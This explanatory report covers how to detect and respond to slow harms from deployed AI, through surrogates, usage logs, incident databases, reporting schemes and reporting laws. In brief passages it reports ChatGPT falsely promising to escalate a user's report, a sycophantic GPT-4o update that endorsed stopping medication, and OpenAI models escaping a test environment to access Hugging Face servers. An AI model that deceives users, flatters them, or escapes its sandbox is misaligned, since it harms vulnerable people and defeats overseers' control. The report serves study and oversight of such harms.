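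Irregular heartbeats predicted death, so they met the first condition for a surrogate, but they failed the second. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which can trigger a dangerous arrhythmia in tissue with a poor blood supply. They also argue that doctors have applied the trial's result too widely, since most of its patients had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days. In a later study of patients with stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% on another class of drugs. However, doctors had chosen the treatments, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Evidence for or against a surrogate in one group of patients may not hold in another.

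### Early measures of late AI harms

Possible surrogates exist for several slow harms from AI, but nobody has shown that any of them meets both conditions.

| Late harm | Possible early measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a chatbot | Daily use and personal disclosure | Distress may cause heavy use |
| Loss of skill | Performance without AI after a short session | The drop may not last |
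| Break-ins through insecure code | Warnings from automatic code checkers | Most warnings don't concern security |

#### Dependence

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at first tended to do so a year later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.43. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and less time with other people largely explained this association. But the indirect association between early intensity and later well-being was only −0.03, so early use predicts later use much better than it predicts harm.

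The survey measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were unhappy, rather than become unhappy through using it. Early use may also reflect novelty. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an older study in which participants had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks and gradually felt less drawn to it.

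Even if early use predicts later harm well, it could stop doing so once a developer targets it. For example, capping daily messages would reduce measured use, but dependent users might move to another chatbot.

#### Skill loss

The best evidence of an effect on skill comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading, participants who lost access did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The experiments show a short-term effect, but they don't show whether a drop after 15 minutes predicts a lasting loss after a year.

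Usage logs may not contain the right measure either. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a puzzle experiment that skill depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. So two people who asked for help equally often could learn very different amounts.

Confidence is a weak substitute for a test of skill because people judge their own ability poorly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three rounds of surveys in which the use of AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2% while participants became less confident in checking answers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's reasoning scores, but they still overestimated how well they had done.

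A study of colonoscopies measured doctors' skill directly. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures of detection did not fall significantly. The decline may therefore be due to differences in the patients rather than a loss of skill.

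#### Insecure code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on public software projects before and after about 300,000 AI-written changes. They found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7% of those they could track were still present in the latest version of the code. However, 89.3% of all the problems were "code smells", which make software harder to maintain but are not errors or security flaws.

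The 22.7% is also censored. Developers have had less time to fix a problem from last month than one from two years ago, so some of the surviving problems will disappear later. A checker's warnings don't show how many of the problems let an attacker in, which is the number that matters most for safety. The study could identify AI-written code only where the project's records named the tool, so its results may not apply to code that programmers pasted in without saying so.

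### When the model has already changed

Surrogates would matter less if a model stayed in use long enough for its harms to appear. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, it would release more than ten further models in the six months that a harm might take to appear.

Suppose a developer releases an assistant in January and replaces it with a new version every two months. The first version causes a harm that appears six months after use, so the cases arrive in July and August, when the fourth version is in use. The developer blames the fourth version and withdraws it at the end of August. The withdrawal appears to have worked because the cases then stop, but they stop because nobody has used the first version since February.

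Recording only the version in use at the time of the report would therefore make the error worse. A useful log shows which version each person used, when and for how long. It also records changes to safety filters, instructions and features such as memory, since these can change behaviour without a new model. The developer has to keep the log for longer than the slowest harm takes to appear, which conflicts with deleting user data promptly for privacy.

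Even with complete logs, we can't separate the effects of different versions if everyone used them in the same way. Suppose harm adds up steadily with use, and let a and b be the extra cases per 10,000 people caused by each hour with versions 1 and 2.

| Group | Hours with version 1 | Hours with version 2 | Extra cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late switchers | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| Early switchers | 10 | 30 | 5 |

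The two rows give the equations 30a + 10b = 7 and 10a + 30b = 5, so a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. Version 1 is twice as harmful per hour as version 2. If everyone had spent 20 hours with each version, there would be 6 extra cases and a single equation, 20a + 20b = 6, which holds however those cases are divided between the versions. Staggered releases, preferably in random order, create the differences in use needed to estimate each version's harm separately.

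#### Following the same users for years

Logs record what people used but rarely what happened to them. To find out, researchers need a long-term cohort, a group of people whom they question at fixed intervals whether or not anyone reports a harm. Combined with the version logs, a cohort would show how long harms take to appear and whether early measures predict them. It should include people who have stopped using the product, as the Character.AI survey did with 108 former users. It should also include people who never used the product, because self-controlled designs work poorly for continuous use.

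Cohorts are better for studying common harms than rare ones. In a cohort of 10,000 people, a harm that affects 1% would produce about 100 cases, enough to study its timing, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 would produce only about one case.

The other difficulty is that participants drop out, as 63% did in the Character.AI survey. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users become dependent, and a year later researchers reach 20% of the dependent users and 40% of the others. They would find 20 dependent users among the 380 people they reached, or about 5%, when the true share is 10%. Recruiting more people wouldn't correct this bias. Researchers could instead try harder to reach a random sample of the people who didn't answer, and use those results to estimate how many cases the survey missed.

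## What incident databases and usage logs reveal about deployed AI

Estimating how often deployed AI causes harm requires a count of harms and a count of uses, and hardly any organisation has both. Public databases record harms that reached the news, but not how much people used the systems involved. AI companies have usage data but rarely know what happened to the users afterwards.

### What each source can count

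The AI Incident Database indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are news articles. The database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, up from 1,200 in October 2025, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026).

This growth of a third in about nine months doesn't mean that harm grew by a third. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 include events from other periods. In September the database's latest entries included a 2024 knife attack and the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. That system apparently worked as intended and a person misused it, so the incident count includes more than AI failures.

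The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects AI-related news headlines from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that such collections can provide only approximate counts of news events by type and severity. A single record may describe one wrong answer or a policy that affected a whole city.

The operators of the MIT AI Incident Tracker use a language model to rate each record in the AI Incident Database, from negligible to catastrophic, on 13 types of harm. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database has only one source. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the ratings miss harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

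| Source | What gets in | What it can count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Harms that someone publicised | Publicised events by type | Amount of use, unpublicised harms |
| Mandatory collision reports | Every collision the law covers | Collisions per mile | Systems outside the law |
| Usage logs | Every conversation with one company's system | Use, and conversations that a detector flags | What happened afterwards |
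| Individual reports | Experiences that people choose to report | Patterns of complaint about one system | People who don't notice the harm or don't report it |

### Self-driving cars in the news and in official records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database.

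One study examined whether analysts could classify an AI harm in phases, as public health agencies classify an epidemic. The six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. The planned method corrects incident counts for late reporting, divides them by exposure and adjusts for media attention. It then assigns each month a phase based on how far the adjusted rate is above or below the average and whether the three-month trend is rising. A month without incidents goes into the first phase.

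The method compares each month with the average of its own series, so a harm that was always common could get the same label as one that was always rare. The label "endemic and mitigated" can therefore mean only that a month was close to average, whether or not anyone had reduced the risk.

The database contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. Most reports appeared quickly, but a minority appeared months or years after the incident. These late reports raised the average delay to 170 days, whereas the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of about 17 days.

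#### How well the two records agree

Abraham and colleagues compared the records over what they report as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, though those dates span only 74. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one count accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Shifting the news reports by two months to allow for delay raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

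The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, or in 13 of 85 months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while the state's phase classification had no month without a collision. In the other 39 months, the phases matched a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. This agreement is still far too weak to use the database as a substitute for the official record.

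The records also differ in coverage, since California counts every collision, however minor, while journalists cover unusual events in any state. A database of news reports might include the most serious crashes and still correlate weakly with collisions overall. Abraham and colleagues could not test this properly because they rated severity on a scale for national security impact, where even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 did not count as severe.

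News coverage can rise while harm falls. When the self-driving company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state record fell almost to zero. But the risk measured from the AI Incident Database rose, because the suspension and the accident behind it attracted so much coverage.

#### Incidents per mile

A count of incidents can stay flat while a system becomes safer. If a fleet has 10 incidents in each of two years while its annual distance rises from 2 million to 10 million miles, its incident rate falls from 5 to 1 per million miles.

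Abraham and colleagues had mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents hardly changed, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years, that would be a fall of about 1.1, or two thirds of the average rate.

One analysis concludes that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The data do not establish this, since the fall in the incident rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). With only 39 incidents, even a halving of the rate between the first two years and the last two would be borderline significant. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

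The trend in the counts depends on the choice of model too. A straight line fitted to all 128 months from 2014 shows no significant change, while a model designed for counts shows incidents rising by 44% roughly every three years (p = 0.007). But the number of cars on the road had grown enormously, so incidents could have risen even if the cars became safer.

### Could experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues accept that their statistical method fails when it has only news reports. They argue that a panel of experts should decide the phase instead, using both the incident data and the panel's knowledge of the industry. The experts would know which companies had expanded, whether an incident involved a truly autonomous car, and who could act on a warning.

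Their evidence is an example of such reasoning, and they did not convene a panel. They set aside Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising the car, and focused on California. From the remaining reports they picked three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. They say these events mark two of the most important shifts in the official collision record.

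This is a weak test because two dates chosen at random would often pass it. A statistical search of the official record had found shifts in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The two Cruise dates are six months and two months from the nearest shift, but about three quarters of all months between January 2019 and February 2025 are within six months of one.

The reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. That may be true, but a panel that assumed it could not detect that a new version had worse brakes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their example identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

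In a fair test, several expert panels would independently assign phases from the news reports, without seeing the official record. Their agreement with the official phases could then be compared with the statistical method's kappa of 0.062. Other panels should do the same task without the incident database, to show whether the database helps.

### Deepfakes and the problem of measuring use

No official record exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a measure of exposure, they used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users star projects that interest them to bookmark them. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake projects and halved the value of each star every two years.

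The model predicts the number of incidents from these stars and from Google searches for "deepfake", and treats the unexplained part as risk. This measure rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023.

GitHub stars are a poor proxy for use. A programmer may star a project and never run it, while a criminal may make thousands of deepfakes with a commercial app that has no GitHub page. If incidents rose tenfold and stars rose fivefold, the model's estimate of risk per use would double, even if actual use had risen twentyfold and the risk per use had halved.

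Abraham and colleagues checked that the result held when stars lost half their value after six, 12 or 24 months, and under various other settings. Every version still relied on stars, so these checks could not show whether stars track use. The researchers say their results describe patterns of reporting relative to how available the tools are, not a true rate of harm.

The label for the period since 2022 was partly a matter of judgment. Their six-phase rules produced "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. The two labels call for different policies, and such claims can spread quickly. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* reported the claim as the finding of a study.

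### Incidents that do not reach company filings

Companies listed on the US stock market must file annual and quarterly reports, as well as reports on major events. Chincholikar and Chawla examined whether known AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

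| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies had become more likely to disclose incidents, so an investor could mistake this rise for growing openness about them.

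The incidents that appeared in the filings had mostly cost a lot of money or led to legal action. Zillow reported losses of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, appeared in the filings.

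The exact number is slightly uncertain. A second reviewer disagreed with how all three incidents in the legal category had been classified, and the researchers later decided that, for one of them, a filing did identify the incident itself. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two categories and found nothing that their search had missed. By the rule of three, the search could still have missed up to about 7% of such cases, or roughly 20 of the 300, but disclosure would still be rare.

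Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing incident does not mean a company broke the law, since many incidents have no material effect on its finances. The sample also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the matched incidents.

The study does not cover harms that companies knew about but journalists did not, because it started from news reports. For the same reason, its two sources are not independent, as a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of incidents would require.

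### Monitoring through usage logs

A company's own logs show how much people used its system, and can also show which version they used and what they talked about. Companies search these logs with automatic classifiers, programs that summarise groups of conversations, and human reviewers.

#### Automatic classifiers

A classifier can check every conversation, but when a harm is rare, most of its flags are false, and it covers only harms that someone has thought to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see the scale of disturbing conversations at the time. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so a count of flags would have missed the evidence in the logs.

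The case of Allan Brooks shows how a harm can go unnoticed even when a suitable detector exists. For almost a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had made discoveries on which the world's fate depended. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes an analysis of more than a million words of the conversation by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, which shows that the tools could recognise the problem, but not that OpenAI was running them on the conversation at the time.

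When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through the chat. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A user who believed that reply would have had no reason to report the problem elsewhere, and the case would have been missing from a count of user reports, just as if nobody had noticed it.

#### Summaries of groups of conversations

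Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to search for. Clio represents each conversation in a batch as a list of numbers, so that similar conversations are close together, and groups them with k-means clustering. This method chooses k points as centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then labels each group, and analysts can study the labels without reading users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues had a similar aim when they searched for new kinds of misbehaviour at OpenAI.

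Grouping conversations works better for finding common uses than rare violations. Suppose again that 10,000 of a million conversations concern medicine doses and that all 100 violations are among them. The program might accurately label this group "questions about medicine doses", but the label would not reveal that 1% of the answers were dangerous. The violations would form their own group only if they looked different from correct answers about doses.

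A developer who suspected that such questions were risky could still use the label to learn the size of the group. Reviewers could then sample heavily from that group and weight the results, as in importance sampling. Dai and colleagues note that Clio examines all kinds of conversations, while user reports concentrate on those that someone found problematic.

#### Human review and its limits

People can judge cases that a classifier can't, but there are too many for them to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

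OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. To spend five minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,800 reviewers working 40 hours a week for this type of harm alone. A smaller team could review a random sample to estimate how common the problem was, but it would miss most of the people in danger.

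Human review also reduces users' privacy. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. A larger review team would expose more of this information.

#### What happens after the conversation

Even a perfect review of usage logs would usually not show the outcome. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a person who, according to the Canadian police, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge the following February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account without telling the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the account for violating its usage policy and described immediate steps it was taking in response to what it had learned.

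The logs of this case would have ended with a successful detection and a ban. The shooting happened eight months later, outside the company's view. The case is also weak evidence of how dangerous flagged users are in general, because judging that would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what their owners did later.

A company can try to involve someone who sees the user offline. OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, in addition to the parental controls it had introduced in September 2025. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the safeguards did not alert parents as intended. Even when an alert reaches a parent, the company learns the outcome only if the parent tells it.

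### Collecting reports from the people affected

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic way to learn from users, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Each scheme covers one AI system and accepts reports from anyone that system affects, including users' relatives. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns that require action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

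A hospital might collect reports from staff who use an AI scribe, a program that writes medical notes from a recorded appointment. In each report, staff would include the scribe's text, their corrections and a comment. If many reports concerned medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and ask the developer to fix the problem.

In September 2026, the AI Incident Database listed the case of an Australian patient whose medical record falsely mentioned psychedelic mushrooms because an AI scribe made a mistake. A single report shows that such an error can happen, while combining reports about the same product could show whether it recurs and under what circumstances.

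The proposal also goes further than a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find faults and usually deals with each fault separately. It involves looking for a pattern across reports that would each seem minor.

The main evidence that users can reveal unexpected harms comes from informal reports. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, users posted examples on social media of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication or endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, although no formal scheme had collected these complaints.

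The harm in this example is a kind that people readily post about online, because the update affected almost everyone and the results were often funny or shocking. A fault that gave wrong doses to a few hundred kidney patients would produce fewer and less striking posts. Dai and colleagues argue that a formal scheme could find such harms, but they know of no public scheme in mainstream use for AI, so nobody has tested this on a large scale.

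Reports can also show changes in how people use a system. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Researchers could have noticed this almost as it happened, but they could not tell from the posts how common such use was or whether GPT-4o had caused the increase.

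The scheme would still depend on people noticing the harm. Brooks tried to report his conversation only after he stopped believing what ChatGPT had told him, and someone who still held the delusion would have seen nothing to report. Accepting reports from relatives helps, but they may not know which system the person used or what it wrote.

A developer that runs its own incident database can combine the reports with its logs, which show how much the system was used and which version was running, but it may not want to publish an embarrassing result. An independent administrator doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it can't calculate an incident rate or run the betting-based test for over-represented groups unless the developer shares its usage figures.

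### Models that no provider can observe

Log monitoring works only when a company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer then has no record of those conversations to search for violations.

Download counts measure use no better than GitHub stars do. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Suppose people have downloaded a model a million times and reported 1,000 harms. If each copy was used for 100 conversations, the rate would be one reported harm per 100,000 conversations. If each was used for 10,000, it would be one per 10 million. Companies that host open-weight models for others have logs, but each company's logs cover only its own customers.

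Users can alter an open-weight model or remove its safety filters, so two reports that name the same model may describe systems that behave very differently. This makes the reports hard to combine. Developers also cannot withdraw a dangerous version once people have copies. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of the fatal crash in 2018, but programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority tried to govern them.

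Individual reports can cover such models if users know what they are running. Victims of deepfakes often don't know which model was used, because they see only the fake video or hear only the cloned voice. Banks, police forces and hospitals could count the resulting harms without access to the model. But they would have to estimate how many would have happened anyway, and they could rarely trace a harm to a particular model.

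Social media platforms can see some of what people make with these tools. Abraham and colleagues found that measured deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, while later international agreements and laws had no such effect. They conclude that rules work best where a platform controls distribution. The evidence is weak because the database recorded only about one deepfake incident every five months in those years, so a few missing news stories could have produced the fall.

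## Reporting duties and responses to an alarm

Proving that a system causes a harm can take months or years. A developer or regulator therefore usually has to respond to an alarm before knowing whether it is right. Waiting is one possible response, and it allows any real harm to continue.

### Choosing a response under uncertainty

Suppose p is the probability that the harm is real, and H is the harm that would then occur during the investigation if nobody intervened. A response prevents a share e of that harm and costs C in lost benefits. It is better than waiting if

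p × e × H > C.

The developer pays C whether or not the alarm is correct, but the response prevents harm only if the alarm is correct.

In this formula, p is the probability that the harm is real, not a p-value. To estimate it, the developer also needs to know how often similar suspicions prove right. If 1 in 100 does, the odds are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at the data. Data that are 25 times as probable if the harm is real as if it is not raise the odds to 25 to 99, or a probability of about 20%. Bias in the reports would make this estimate too high.

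Suppose reports suggest that the assistant's medicine advice is causing overdoses. An investigation will take four weeks, and if the problem is real, it will cause 100 serious injuries in that time. The table compares the harm from four responses, measured in equivalent injuries because losing good advice will also harm some people.

| Response | Injuries prevented if the harm is real | Cost | Expected total if p is 20% | Expected total if p is 80% |
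|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate only | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Also warn users | 20 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 64.5 |
| Also block advice about doses | 60 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Withdraw the assistant | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If p is 20%, the best choice is to block advice about doses until the investigation ends. Withdrawing the assistant would be worse than only investigating. Blocking remains best for any p between about 9% and 65%, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate.

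The size of the possible harm matters more. At 20%, investigating without withdrawing the assistant would be best if a real problem would cause only 10 injuries. If it would cause 1,000, the developer should withdraw the assistant.

The calculation gives an injury caused by the assistant the same weight as one caused by its absence. Many people would disagree, since the injured users didn't agree to be harmed for the benefit of others. A regulator who gave injuries from the assistant four times the weight would choose withdrawal even at 20%.

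### From investigation to withdrawal

| Response | What the developer does | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Preserves logs, reads the cases and reruns the conversations | When the cause is clear enough for a decision |
| Warn | Tells users and professionals what to look out for | When better evidence rules out the harm |
| Restrict | Blocks one feature, use or group of users | When a fix passes tests on the cases that raised the alarm |
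| Suspend | Stops all use for a limited time | When a review finds that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
| Withdraw | Ends use of that version | Only for a new version, tested as a new product |

A restriction on certain users works as intended only if the developer can block those users alone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable the models for everyone, so the restriction became a full suspension. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. LBC quotes the company as saying that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

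Before restarting, the developer has to test the fix under the conditions that caused the harm. If an agent left its test environment in 1 of 1,000 runs of a task, 100 clean runs would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because the old version would have a 90% chance of the same result. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that the new rate is below the old one.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidelines from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. It also recommends that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. An executive can weigh the interests of the whole company, but may also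 be under the most pressure to restart.

### The Janssen vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so there was less than one reported case per million doses.

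The clots alone would have been weak evidence. At a background rate of 10 per million people a year, a group of 6.8 million would average about 2.6 such clots every two weeks. But clots with low platelets are much rarer, and the European Medicines Agency had linked that combination to AstraZeneca's similar vaccine a week earlier.

The pause also caused little disruption, because Janssen's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given in the United States and most people could take one of two others. The agencies also used the pause to tell doctors to avoid heparin, which is often used to treat clots but might have made this condition worse.

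By 23 April the count had risen to 15 cases in about 8 million doses. Among women aged 18 to 49, there were about 7 cases per million doses. The government's vaccine advisers considered an estimate that a million doses in this group would prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19. They voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination, and the agencies lifted the pause the same day with a warning about the clots. Nobody had established exactly how the vaccine caused the clots, so the decision to restart was based on comparing risks and benefits, not on having fixed the vaccine.

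That comparison was between Janssen's vaccine and no vaccine. As the other vaccines became easier to get, they became the relevant comparison, and Janssen's looked worse. In December 2021 the advisers recommended the other vaccines over it. The Food and Drug Administration restricted its use in May 2022. By then the agency had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and the rate was about 3.2 cases per million doses, more than three times the rate at the time of the pause.

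Critics argued that the pause would frighten people away from vaccination. In a *Washington Post*–ABC News poll taken during it, only 22% of unvaccinated adults said they would be willing to take Janssen's vaccine. US vaccinations also began to fall in mid-April, but supply was overtaking demand at the time, so the timing doesn't show that the pause caused the decline. Acting on an alarm can still damage trust, and the damage can outlast the pause.

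### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update

The response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update was faster. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Two days later it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published an account of its mistakes on 2 May. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Its automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it.

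Part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward favoured flattery. The trial had the same weakness, since a flattering model is likely to please the people who try it. The testers' unease was limited evidence, but it was less affected by the training than the users' approval was.

The decision rule would have favoured delay. Users already had a working version, so waiting another two weeks for a proper test would have had little downside, and even a small chance of serious harm to vulnerable users would have justified the wait. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a release over such concerns even when the numerical results looked good. The company could reverse its mistake within days because it still had the previous version and controlled every copy of the new one.

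### Who must report an incident

OpenAI's users could see the flattery themselves, but outsiders may learn of an incident inside a company only if the company reports it.

| Regime | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
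| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring, and for some regulated products | Serious incidents | National authorities, usually within 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
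| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours |
| US federal process | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | The White House task force, immediately |

Some of these duties do not apply yet. The EU's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code sets more exact deadlines, including 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health.

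The EU's duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect so far. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, a hospital's AI supplier may have duties under medical device law, but the AI Act adds little. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

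The federal process is the newest and the least defined. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". The statement did not specify what would happen to a company that did not comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The three agencies' more detailed guidelines, published the next day, remain voluntary.

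### The breach of Hugging Face

The first major test of these rules came in summer 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, an incident qualifies only if it involves a catastrophe or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of one. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a software company can easily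 meet none of these conditions. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have accepted his stricter earlier bill.

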